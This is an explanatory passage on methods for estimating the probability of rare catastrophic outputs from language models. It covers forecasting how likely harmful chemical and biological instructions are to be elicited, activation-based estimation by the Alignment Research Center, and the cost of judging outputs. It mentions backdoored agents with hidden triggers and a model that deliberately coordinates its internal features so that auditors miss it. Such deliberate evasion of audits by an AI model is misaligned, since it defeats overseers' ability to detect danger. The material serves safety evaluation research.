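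The method was tested on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The forecasts used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fits a log-normal distribution to all the queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time.

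Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output when each query runs once. This chance can be high even if each query is very unlikely to produce one. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, the chance of at least one is 63%. With 1,000 evaluation queries, the average forecast error was 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20.

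Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence containing harmful instructions. This probability can be computed from the model's word probabilities in a single run, but it excludes every other wording of the same instructions. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 outputs for each of 10,000 queries and searched them for a keyword. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

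The method can work only if the observed queries contain some sign of the rarer failures. A payment agent's elicitation probability is zero for every number except its trigger, so a sample that misses the trigger contains only zeros and gives the method no line to extrapolate.

### Estimating risk from a network's internals

The Alignment Research Center wants to estimate the probability of a catastrophe without finding an input that causes one. Its approach joins the model to a catastrophe detector, also a neural network, to form one larger network that outputs 1 if the model's action would be catastrophic and 0 otherwise.

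The method starts with a description of the whole input distribution and works out how each layer changes it, without running this network on particular inputs. In the simplest version, the description is a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, specified by an average for each activation and a covariance for each pair of activations. After a layer is applied, the result is usually not Gaussian, so the method replaces it with the Gaussian that has the same averages and covariances. The estimate is the probability that the last layer outputs a 1.

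This kind of analysis could detect risks far too small to sample. Suppose the detector flags an action only if it is "too large" in 20 directions at once, and that for each direction the auditor finds a feature of the model that causes this. If each feature is active on one input in 100 and they are independent, the probability that all 20 are active is

(1/100)^20 = 10^−40.

The estimate depends heavily on the features being independent. If a single hidden condition switched on all 20 features together, the true probability could be as high as one in 100. A model that caused catastrophes deliberately might coordinate its features this way.

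In 2024 the Alignment Research Center acknowledged that its methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling in experiments. Wu and Hilton, who both worked there, published detailed results soon afterwards. Their main method that uses the model's internals splits the final activations for each input into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 inputs into about 4.3 billion artificial sets of activations, enough in principle to detect a probability of 10^−9. The method beat direct sampling but did worse than both forms of importance sampling.

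One weakness is that uncorrelated parts can still be dependent. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which uses the same experimental setting, points out that this can bias the estimate when the activations are not Gaussian. For example, suppose the first part is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the second is its square. They are uncorrelated, but recombining them would pair a first part of 0 with a second part of 1 in two-ninths of cases, although that pair never occurs.

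Wu and Hilton still see a reason to study a model's internals. For example, if a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, finding an input that produces a chosen output is computationally infeasible. But anyone can estimate the probability of that output by treating the hash as random.

The Alignment Research Center considers the layer-by-layer version fundamentally flawed, for two reasons. The first is that it discards information about how earlier layers calculated their results. Suppose one layer calculates a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the next layer calculates it again and checks that the answers match. They always match, but a method that models them as two separate coin tosses puts the probability of a match at 50%.

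The second problem arises with functions like the payment agents. Suppose half of all agents are safe, the other half fail on one of N reference numbers, and no feasible calculation can tell the two kinds apart. A reasonable estimate of any agent's failure rate is 1/(2N), or about one in two million. But if the estimate has to be the agent's failure rate on some distribution of real inputs, it can be above zero only if the agent fails on some input, and the method cannot determine whether it does. The Alignment Research Center therefore suggests estimating from general properties of the activations, such as their averages and covariances, even if no distribution of real inputs could produce them.

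The organisation aims to detect models that sometimes decide to act catastrophically, which does not require precise estimates. It hopes to start with an estimate that treats the network as random, then update it with the information that training used to produce the model. Without that update, the estimate would be the same for a safe agent and a faulty one, so it could not clear either. Even with the update, a model might expect a particular input that the auditors cannot foresee. If their input distribution leaves out that input, an accurate estimate for the distribution would miss the danger.

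### How many outputs need judging

In these experiments, a computer classified each output as a failure or not. The table shows how many classifications each method needs and whether it can help with an unknown trigger.

| Method | Source of randomness | Unknown trigger | Outputs to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Outputs for a fixed request | Not addressed | 500 to 1,000 per request |
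| Yang and colleagues | Outputs for a fixed prompt | Not addressed | 38,400 in training, then at least 128 |
| Wu and Hilton, importance sampling | Inputs | Only if the search can find it | Up to 65,536 per target |
| Eshra and colleagues | Inputs | Only if responses show how close it is | 200 to 3,700 |
| Jones and colleagues | Inputs and outputs | Only if observed queries show signs of it | None for a fixed sentence, otherwise about 100 per query |
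| Alignment Research Center | Inputs | Yes, in principle | None per input, but it needs a detector |

If an investigator spent ten minutes judging each output, the 500 samples that Angell and colleagues need for one request would take 83 hours, while 10,000 direct samples would take about 1,670 hours. Judging 1,000 samples for each of their 313 requests would take about 52,000 hours. Judging the training outputs that Yang and colleagues use for a single event would take 6,400 hours, not counting the outputs judged for the estimate itself.

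An automatic judge is much cheaper than human review, but more samples cannot remove its errors. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, the estimates will average at least about 10^−4, even if the true probability is 10^−9. A person could review the flagged answers, but importance sampling deliberately makes failures common, so it can increase the reviewer's work while reducing the number of runs. If half of 500 answers from the proposal distribution are harmful, the person has about 250 to review. In 10,000 direct samples with a true probability of 10^−4, the judge would flag about two answers, one of them a false alarm.
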